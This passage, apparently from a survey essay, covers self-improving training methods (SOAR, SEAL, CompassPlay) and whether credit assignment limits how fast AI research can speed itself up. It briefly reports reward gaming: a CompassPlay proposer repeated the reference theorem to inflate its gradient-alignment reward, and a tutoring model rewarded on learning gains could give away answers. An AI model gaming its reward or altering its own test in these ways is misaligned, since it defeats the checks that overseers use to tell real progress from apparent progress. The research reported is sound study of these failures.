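Sundaram and colleagues kept the questions that had led to new starting points and trained fresh students on them together with the hard problems. They tested the students on other hard problems from the same collection, MATH. Students trained only on hard problems solved 9.6% of the test problems at least once in 32 attempts. Adding SOAR's questions raised this by 9.3 percentage points. Making four times as many attempts at each hard problem during training, without new questions, raised it by only 2.8 points. On HARP, a second collection of competition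 problems, SOAR's questions added 4.2 points.

Students gained more when the researchers instead added the full MATH training set of 6,750 human-written problems. The questions SOAR had written for MATH, at most a few hundred, produced about three quarters of that gain.

The researchers also trained teachers to write questions that the student would solve about half the time. These teachers were less reliable, and one of the three had students that made little or no progress. The teachers' questions were also much less varied. On a measure of how many distinct ideas a set of 128 questions contains, the untrained model's questions scored 34.9, SOAR's 28.3 and the difficulty-trained teachers' 10.8.

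Only 33% of SOAR's questions came with a fully correct answer, compared with 55% for the difficulty-trained teachers. This is surprising because reinforcement learning on a wrong answer key rewards the student for mistakes. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that varied and coherent questions matter more than correct answers for a student that is stuck. The difference in variety fits this explanation, but they didn't test the effects of correctness and variety separately.

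In new attempts, the untrained model solved roughly 8% of the hard problems at least once in 32 tries, so SOAR mostly made very rare successes less rare. The main experiments used one small model, though Sundaram's *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability* mentions new results that show the same trend in a model with 8 billion weights. The trained teacher was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems itself, which suggests that writing useful exercises and solving difficult problems are partly separate skills.

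Rewarding progress makes the choice of test very important. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trained tutoring models on their students' learning gains and found that such a reward can favour either teaching or giving away the answer, depending on how the gain is measured. A tutor that gives away the answer will score very well if the student is then tested on the same question.

### SEAL

A model can also write its own training material about something it has just read. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) compares this to a student rewriting lecture notes before an exam. In the paper's method, SEAL, a model reads a passage and writes a *self-edit*, in this case a list of the passage's implications. An inner loop trains a small set of added weights on the list. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy determines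 the reward for the self-edit. In the outer loop, the model learns to imitate the self-edits that worked best. Zweiger and colleagues also tried GRPO and PPO for the outer loop but found them unstable.

The table shows the accuracy of a model with 7 billion weights on these questions, after it trained on one passage at a time or on 200 passages together:

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
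|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the untrained model's notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and SEAL's notes | 47.0% | 43.8% |

With one passage, SEAL's notes were about as useful as those of GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. The table also shows that notes from the untrained model added 6.2 points in this setting, and training the model to write them in the outer loop added another 7.3. With 200 passages, the outer loop added only 2.8. It had rewarded notes for their effect on a single passage, so SEAL may have learned less about which notes work well in a large mixture.

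In a second experiment, the self-edit specified how the model would train on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. The model could select from a menu of ways to vary the examples, such as rotating them, and set the learning rate and the number of passes. The share of self-edits that led to a correct answer rose from 20% to 72.5%. The test was small, with five self-edits for each of eight puzzles, so the final figure represents 29 successes out of 40. The researchers had also chosen puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and a human-designed configuration solved all of them.

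Computing each reward takes much longer than checking a maths answer, because the model has to be trained and then tested. Zweiger and colleagues report 30 to 45 seconds per self-edit. They used two rounds of 50 passages, with five self-edits per passage, which comes to about four to six hours if the evaluations run one after another. Each reward also depends on the model's weights at the time, so it may no longer apply once those weights change. SEAL therefore has to keep generating and testing new self-edits.

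When the model made a series of self-edits and kept the changes, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell, which is known as *catastrophic forgetting*. This is partly a credit assignment problem, because SEAL scores each self-edit only on its own passage and ignores any damage to earlier knowledge. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising such losses in the reward, but retesting the model on what it already knew would make each evaluation even longer. SEAL also needs a set of questions for every passage, which most text doesn't have, though the model might be able to write its own.

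### Crediting a single training example

SOAR evaluates 64 questions at a time, while *data attribution* estimates how much a single training example changed a model's later behaviour. The direct method is to retrain the model without the example and compare the results, which is a difference reward for data. Doing this for each of 10,000 examples would take 10,000 extra training runs.

There is a much quicker estimate for a single small update. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the model's loss on example $x$, and let $g_{\text{ref}}$ be the gradient of its loss on some reference problems that matter. If the model takes a step of size $\alpha$ to reduce its loss on $x$, its loss on the reference problems falls by approximately

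$$\alpha\,\langle g(x),\, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle$$

where the brackets mean that we multiply the two gradients component by component and add up the products. TracIn, a 2020 method, uses this estimate and adds up an example's effects over the course of training. The formula is also a meta-gradient. If every example had an adjustable weight in the inner step, this would be the effect of that weight on later performance.

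Suppose the reference gradient is $(2, 1)$ and the step size is 0.01. An example with the gradient $(3, -1)$ scores $6 - 1 = 5$, so training on it should reduce the reference loss by about 0.05. An example with the gradient $(1, -3)$ scores $2 - 3 = -1$, so training on it should increase the loss by about 0.01. The two gradients have the same length, and the model might find the examples equally difficult.

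*CompassPlay* (2026) uses this idea to reward a proposer. It divides the score by the lengths of both gradients, leaving the cosine of the angle between them, so that a problem can't score highly just by having a large gradient. GradAlign, another recent method, uses a similar score to select existing problems for reinforcement learning. In one *CompassPlay* experiment, the proposer wrote programming tasks for a model with 7 billion weights, and the reference was a set of 32 maths problems that it never saw. Replacing a reward for difficulty with this one raised average accuracy from 56.9% to 58.4% on programming and from 47.7% to 50.4% on maths. Each figure averages three runs. The programming gain is well outside the variation between runs, but the maths gain is less certain. In a single run without a reward for the proposer, maths accuracy was 48.0%, so the reward for difficulty apparently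 didn't help on maths.

The paper also compares the method with its own reimplementation of SOAR. Each SOAR step needed 16 separate training runs and produced only two to four different reward values for 256 questions. Twenty SOAR steps took 109 GPU-hours, while 200 steps of CompassPlay took 95 and led to higher accuracy. The reimplementation was run only once, so the result is better evidence of how much compute it takes to measure progress directly than of how well SOAR can perform.

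Like a greedy meta-gradient, the quick estimate measures only the effect of one small step from the current weights. A preparatory exercise may get a low score if it helps only after the solver has practised something else. SOAR can detect benefits that appear within ten updates, but it would also miss an exercise whose benefit appears only after a hundred.

A proposer can also exploit the estimate. In a second experiment, CompassPlay had a proposer write theorems based on ones the solver had already proved. The proposer could see the theorem whose proof served as the reference, and the easiest way to match that proof's gradient was to repeat the theorem, often with the names changed. After 75 rounds, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies. Although novelty is a poor goal by itself, the researchers used it to prevent this copying by multiplying the reward by a measure of how much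 the new theorem differed from the old one. The solver then proved as many theorems as it had with a reward for difficulty, using 40% less computation, though the researchers ran each method only once.

### The objection that people still design the loop

One objection to calling these systems self-improving is that people designed the loop and the system fills in only one part of it. That description is largely correct. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code, but that SEAL and the paper's own experiments allow only training data and a few settings, which a fixed procedure then applies. Sundaram and colleagues chose SOAR's hard problems, the length of each test and the threshold for a new starting point. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) trains a solver on practice problems that a proposer writes for one difficult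 target, but people choose the target and how both models learn.

A fixed loop can still find things its designers didn't know. DiscoRL used an ordinary, hand-designed outer procedure, yet it found a learning rule that beat the rules people had written over decades. SEAL's simple outer loop trained a small model to write notes as useful as those of a much stronger model.

The objection is stronger against the idea that such improvements compound. Disco103's weights stay frozen while it trains new agents, and Oh and colleagues didn't use it to discover a successor. SOAR's improved students became starting points for further progress, but at most four times in a run. SEAL's gains diminished after two rounds. All three have less opportunity than DGM-Hyperagents to speed up their own improvement.

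Gaspard tried to remove one human-designed part of DiscoRL, the games, by replacing them with 16 environments made from random neural networks. He chose environments in which a standard method could learn something. The resulting rule did better than its random starting point on all 26 games he tested, including six designed by people, but it scored below DQN on all six of those. Its discovery used less than a hundredth as much experience as Disco57's, so the small budget, the artificial games or both may explain the shortfall.

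Some parts of a learning system need to stay fixed, because if the system can alter or imitate its own test, a higher score no longer shows that it has improved. When CompassPlay's reference came from a theorem that the proposer could copy, the reward stopped measuring useful progress until people changed it. Lenat had to protect some of EURISKO's code for a similar reason. Keeping the outer learning rule fixed doesn't protect the test, so there is less reason to do it. SOAR's teacher, for example, learns by reinforcement learning and could in principle use a discovered rule like Disco103 instead of a hand-designed one. If the teacher then found useful questions with less computation, improving how the system learns would have helped it find better things to learn from.

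## Whether credit assignment limits the speed of self-improvement

Self-improvement can compound only as fast as a system finds out which of its changes worked. A coding agent can learn within minutes whether a new tool helps it pass a test. But a research system that devotes more of its training to long tasks may have to train and use its next model before it can tell whether the change helped, which can take months.

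The argument that credit assignment limits the speed of self-improvement starts from the delay between a research choice and its results. To get better at improving itself, a system must judge which of its choices helped. The benefits of many choices appear only in the next model, or in later projects that build on them. By then the system has made many other choices, and its data and hardware have changed too, so it can't easily tell what caused the improvement. Thinking faster doesn't shorten the training and testing needed to get results. If a research cycle takes one week of thinking and programming and three weeks of training and testing, a machine that thinks a thousand times faster shortens the cycle from four weeks to just over three.

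Blake Richards, who studies learning in brains and machines at McGill University, has cited long-term credit assignment as a reason to doubt that AI systems will improve themselves very quickly. If he is right, bigger models alone won't remove the limit, because there is no evidence about a choice until its consequences occur.

The argument combines two obstacles, confounding and delay, and extra computation helps much more with confounding than with delay. Suppose a change to the training method adds half a point to a model's score, while scores vary by a standard deviation of one point from run to run. A lab needs 32 runs with the change and 32 without it for the effect to be twice the standard error. If each run takes a week, the 64 runs take 64 weeks on one cluster but one week on 64 clusters. The same 64 runs can test twenty changes if the changes don't interact and the lab includes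 each one in a different, balanced half of the runs.

However many clusters a system has, it cannot observe this week what a choice will be worth in six months. It needs an early measurement that predicts the later result, as a value function does in temporal-difference learning. The limit on the speed of self-improvement therefore depends largely on how well quick measurements predict the value of research.

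### Horizon length as a price

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to put a price on late feedback. Her draft report on when AI might transform the world introduced the *effective horizon length* of a task: how much experience a learner needs, on average, to tell whether a small change to its weights has made it better or worse. She measured this in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the time a model takes to do about as much thinking as a person does in a second. The computation needed for training is then roughly

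$$C \approx F \times H \times N$$

where $F$ is the computation the model uses per subjective second, $H$ is the horizon length and $N$ is the number of samples it needs, which grows with the size of the model.

Cotra was unsure which horizon would apply to a transformative system, so she spread her forecast over short, medium and long ranges, centred on about half a minute, nine hours and a year. Each step up multiplies the computation needed for training by a thousand, so training a model on year-long feedback would take a million times as much computation as training it on half-minute feedback.

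The formula did reasonably well in Hilton and colleagues' digit task, where the number of samples needed rose almost linearly with the horizon. But the longer horizons have been a poor guide to what language models would be able to do. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. At a horizon of three eight-hour days, or 86,400 seconds, the formula gives a training cost nearly 100,000 times higher than at one second, which is already a generous horizon for predicting a single token. No lab could have paid that much, so the system must have learned most of what it needed at much shorter horizons.

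In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had come to find training on short horizons more plausible. Training on long horizons could still be necessary for skills a model can't learn from short tasks, such as judging which line of research will matter in a year.

### What more reinforcement learning buys

Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) suggests that training with crude credit takes a lot of computation even at the horizons labs already use. It compares two graphs that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. Both show scores on the AIME mathematics competition, one against the computation used for reinforcement learning and the other against the computation used for *inference*, which means running the finished model and letting it think for longer. A hundred times more inference raised the score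 from about 20% to about 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

The second slope is about half as steep, so reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten for the same gain. Matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord checked this against o3, the next model, where a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score on another version of the test from about 26% to 88%. He thought this inefficiency was consistent with his estimate of how little information each attempt supplies.

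Labs could ignore this while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of their computing budget. The table follows Ord's reasoning and sets the computation for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, at 1. From one row to the next, the computation for reinforcement learning grows tenfold, which improves the model about as much as letting it think three times as long.

| Reinforcement learning before the increase | Total training before | Total training after | Increase in the total |
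|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

In late 2025 Ord thought most leading labs were approaching the third row. He estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning, which is out of reach. In a later version of his paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he allowed for another jump or two in reasoning ability before cheap scaling ended.

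Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply from a research group that tracks AI trends, accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer outputs. It disputes the figure of 10,000 because the slopes come from a handful of points on graphs whose horizontal axes had no numbers. Ord's later version had already dealt with the missing numbers by citing a copy of the graph that showed the relative scale, which matched his reading, but the small number of points is still a problem.

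Epoch AI's stronger objection is that the slope depends on the algorithm. In one scaling study, a newer method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, though with far less computation than o1 or o3 used. If the slope doubles, the factor of 10,000 falls to 100. OpenAI also had little reason to economise when it trained o1 and o3, because reinforcement learning was then a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI thinks that better and more varied training tasks have probably improved the slope since then.

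Inference is getting cheaper too. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell to roughly a third in eight months. An automated researcher thinks by running inference, so its thinking gets cheaper as well.

Ord's estimate measures reinforcement learning as a whole, and credit assignment is only one part of that. Models also learn to write longer solutions as they train, which takes more computation per attempt however well the learner assigns credit. If a better algorithm can double the slope of the training curve, a self-improving system could work on reducing the inefficiency. It could tell fairly quickly whether a new algorithm helps, because the slope can be measured long before a training run ends.

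### Learning from other people's long projects

A system might not need to do much long-term credit assignment itself. People or other models can identify which steps were useful, as a supervisor does for a doctoral student, or grade the system's reasoning without waiting for the outcome. This kind of feedback has already worked well in training language models, but it requires a judge who knows what a good step looks like. A supervisor who has finished twenty projects can recognise a promising experiment, but even the best judges are often wrong at the frontier of AI research.

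Learning to predict text is another way around the problem. Suppose researchers spend two years on a method and then write a paper explaining why it failed. A model that learns to predict the paper's text gets feedback on every token, including the tokens that describe the mistake. The researchers have already done the long-term credit assignment, and the model can learn from their conclusions without repeating the two years of work. People also depend on other people's conclusions, for example when learning to run a company, because they can't start thousands of companies and reinforce whatever came before the profits.

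Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the many techniques in modern AI in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as mostly harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. If so, people did the hardest credit assignment before the machine existed, over centuries of working out what had gone right and wrong. But the written record has gaps and errors. Failed projects often go unpublished, authors can misjudge why they succeeded, and nobody has yet written about the consequences of this year's research choices.

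Systems trained with crude credit assignment have improved very quickly, which is the plainest objection to a tight limit. Pachocki published the *pretraining loss* of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text (here, OpenAI's own code) before reinforcement learning begins. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, this loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The post concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. In those stages, a single result is often used to assign credit to thousands of tokens.

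Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found a smaller but still large effect in open-weight models. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on an index of many benchmarks rose about 52% as fast as for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Some of this improvement comes from longer thinking and from training methods other than reinforcement learning. Still, progress this fast is hard to reconcile with the idea that crude credit assignment had already nearly stopped learning.

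### Automated research in 2026

By 2026, AI companies had their own agents doing part of the research, so the bottleneck argument could meet some evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often agents completed research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time the task would take a person | March | October |
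|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If a barrier were limiting progress on longer tasks, their success rate should have risen less than that of shorter tasks. In percentage points, the two rates rose almost equally, while the odds of success rose 2.9-fold for the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold for the longer ones. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so some of the improvement could reflect better choices of task. Even an eight-hour task is very short compared with the months that a research decision can take to produce results.

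Success also varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for running and serving models. Quick feedback can't explain this difference, because a programmer can usually run and time such code within minutes. The serving code may be harder to write, or depend on more of the surrounding system.

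The bottleneck argument is stronger for choices about what to work on. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens agents produced. OpenAI wrote that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key pretraining insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

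The small share of tokens spent on planning is weaker evidence than it looks, because a one-page plan can lead to millions of tokens of programming. Researchers may also keep the planning for themselves because they enjoy it or feel responsible for it. The insights for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that agents can contribute ideas, at least where a training run can test them.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) tested the less structured kind of work more directly and found that frontier agents still struggled with it. The researchers call the result tentative and plan to use larger samples and newer models. They acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate on self-improvement, and they included collaborators who did not all share it.

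METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked for signs that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that the company's scores on well-specified tasks were rising 1.9 times as fast as in the past (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But it had no controlled comparison, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

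The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed a different cause in a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The comment notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Anthropic may have sped up later because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, and agents in 2024 were too weak for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's acceleration. If this is right, the figure of 1.9 is weak evidence about automated research, but it counts in favour of reinforcement learning, even with crude credit assignment.

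Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* offers some support for a link between quick feedback and faster progress. It found an acceleration at about the time that labs began to use more reinforcement learning, but none in an index built from WeirdML V2. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Gains therefore seem to be larger on the kinds of tasks models train on, and labs train mostly on tasks they can check. But heavier training on those tasks would help even if feedback on every other task were equally quick.

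None of these data isolate the effect of delay. Besides how soon anyone learns the result, the tasks differ in difficulty, in how much relevant text the models have read, and in how much practice they have had. A lab could test delay more directly by giving two groups of agents the same series of research projects and letting only one group see intermediate results. If the agents could learn from one project to the next, the gap in performance between the groups would show how much early feedback helped.

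### The fall in pretraining loss

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports METR's analysis of OpenAI's loss data for 13 models. Log perplexity, the usual form of this loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Pretraining research has unusually good feedback. Every training run produces a precise loss from the first hour onwards, and small runs help to predict the results of larger ones. If agents can speed up any research, they should be able to speed up this kind first. The acceleration and the agents' reported insights for GPT-6.2 Astra fit that expectation.

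It is also consistent with automation playing little part. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After fixing its problems, the company could apply a backlog of human ideas and a large amount of unused computing power within a few months. The earlier failure would also have made the old rate of progress unusually low, which inflates the ratio of seven.

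On gw's account, the data are a good example of the delay that the bottleneck argument describes. Some ideas from 2024 would not have shown their value in a full-sized model until 2026, and because they all arrived together, it is hard to say how much each one contributed.

The figure has other limits. Don't Worry About the Vase reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though the blog expresses doubt about this. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, so a lower loss can't show that credit assignment in that stage has improved. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indexes of capability show no matching break in trend, and METR researchers have suggested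 that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

### When a small test misleads

Even in pretraining, a quick test can mispredict a slow result. Suppose a lab has 100 ideas, ten of which would help in a full-sized model. A small test passes eight of the ten good ideas and nine of the other 90, so the lab needs only 17 full-sized tests instead of 100. But if the two rejected good ideas help only at large scale, the lab will keep missing ideas like them, and a system that learns its research judgement from small tests will learn to avoid such ideas. Wu and colleagues found the same kind of bias when they chose learning rates after only 100 updates.

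Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of such an idea. A design might make training only 1.1 times as efficient in a run of $10^{20}$ calculations but 4 times as efficient in a run of $10^{25}$. His concern is with forecasts of self-improvement on a fixed stock of hardware. In many models of this process, the outcome depends on

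$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of algorithmic efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research inputs}}$$

Progress speeds up if $r$ is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Past estimates of $r$ may be too high because labs kept building larger computers, which increased the benefit of algorithms they had already discovered.

Davidson illustrates the size of the error with more invented numbers. A company trains a model with $10^{25}$ calculations in 2025 and a better one with $3 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed $10^{26}$ calculations to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. If the company instead runs the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale, the 2025 algorithms need only $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ calculations to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain.

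Davidson considers the correction small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their training runs grow little in that time. The correction could still matter near the threshold. Going from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, which would turn an $r$ of 1.2 into 0.9. He calls on AI companies to publish the data needed to determine the real figure.
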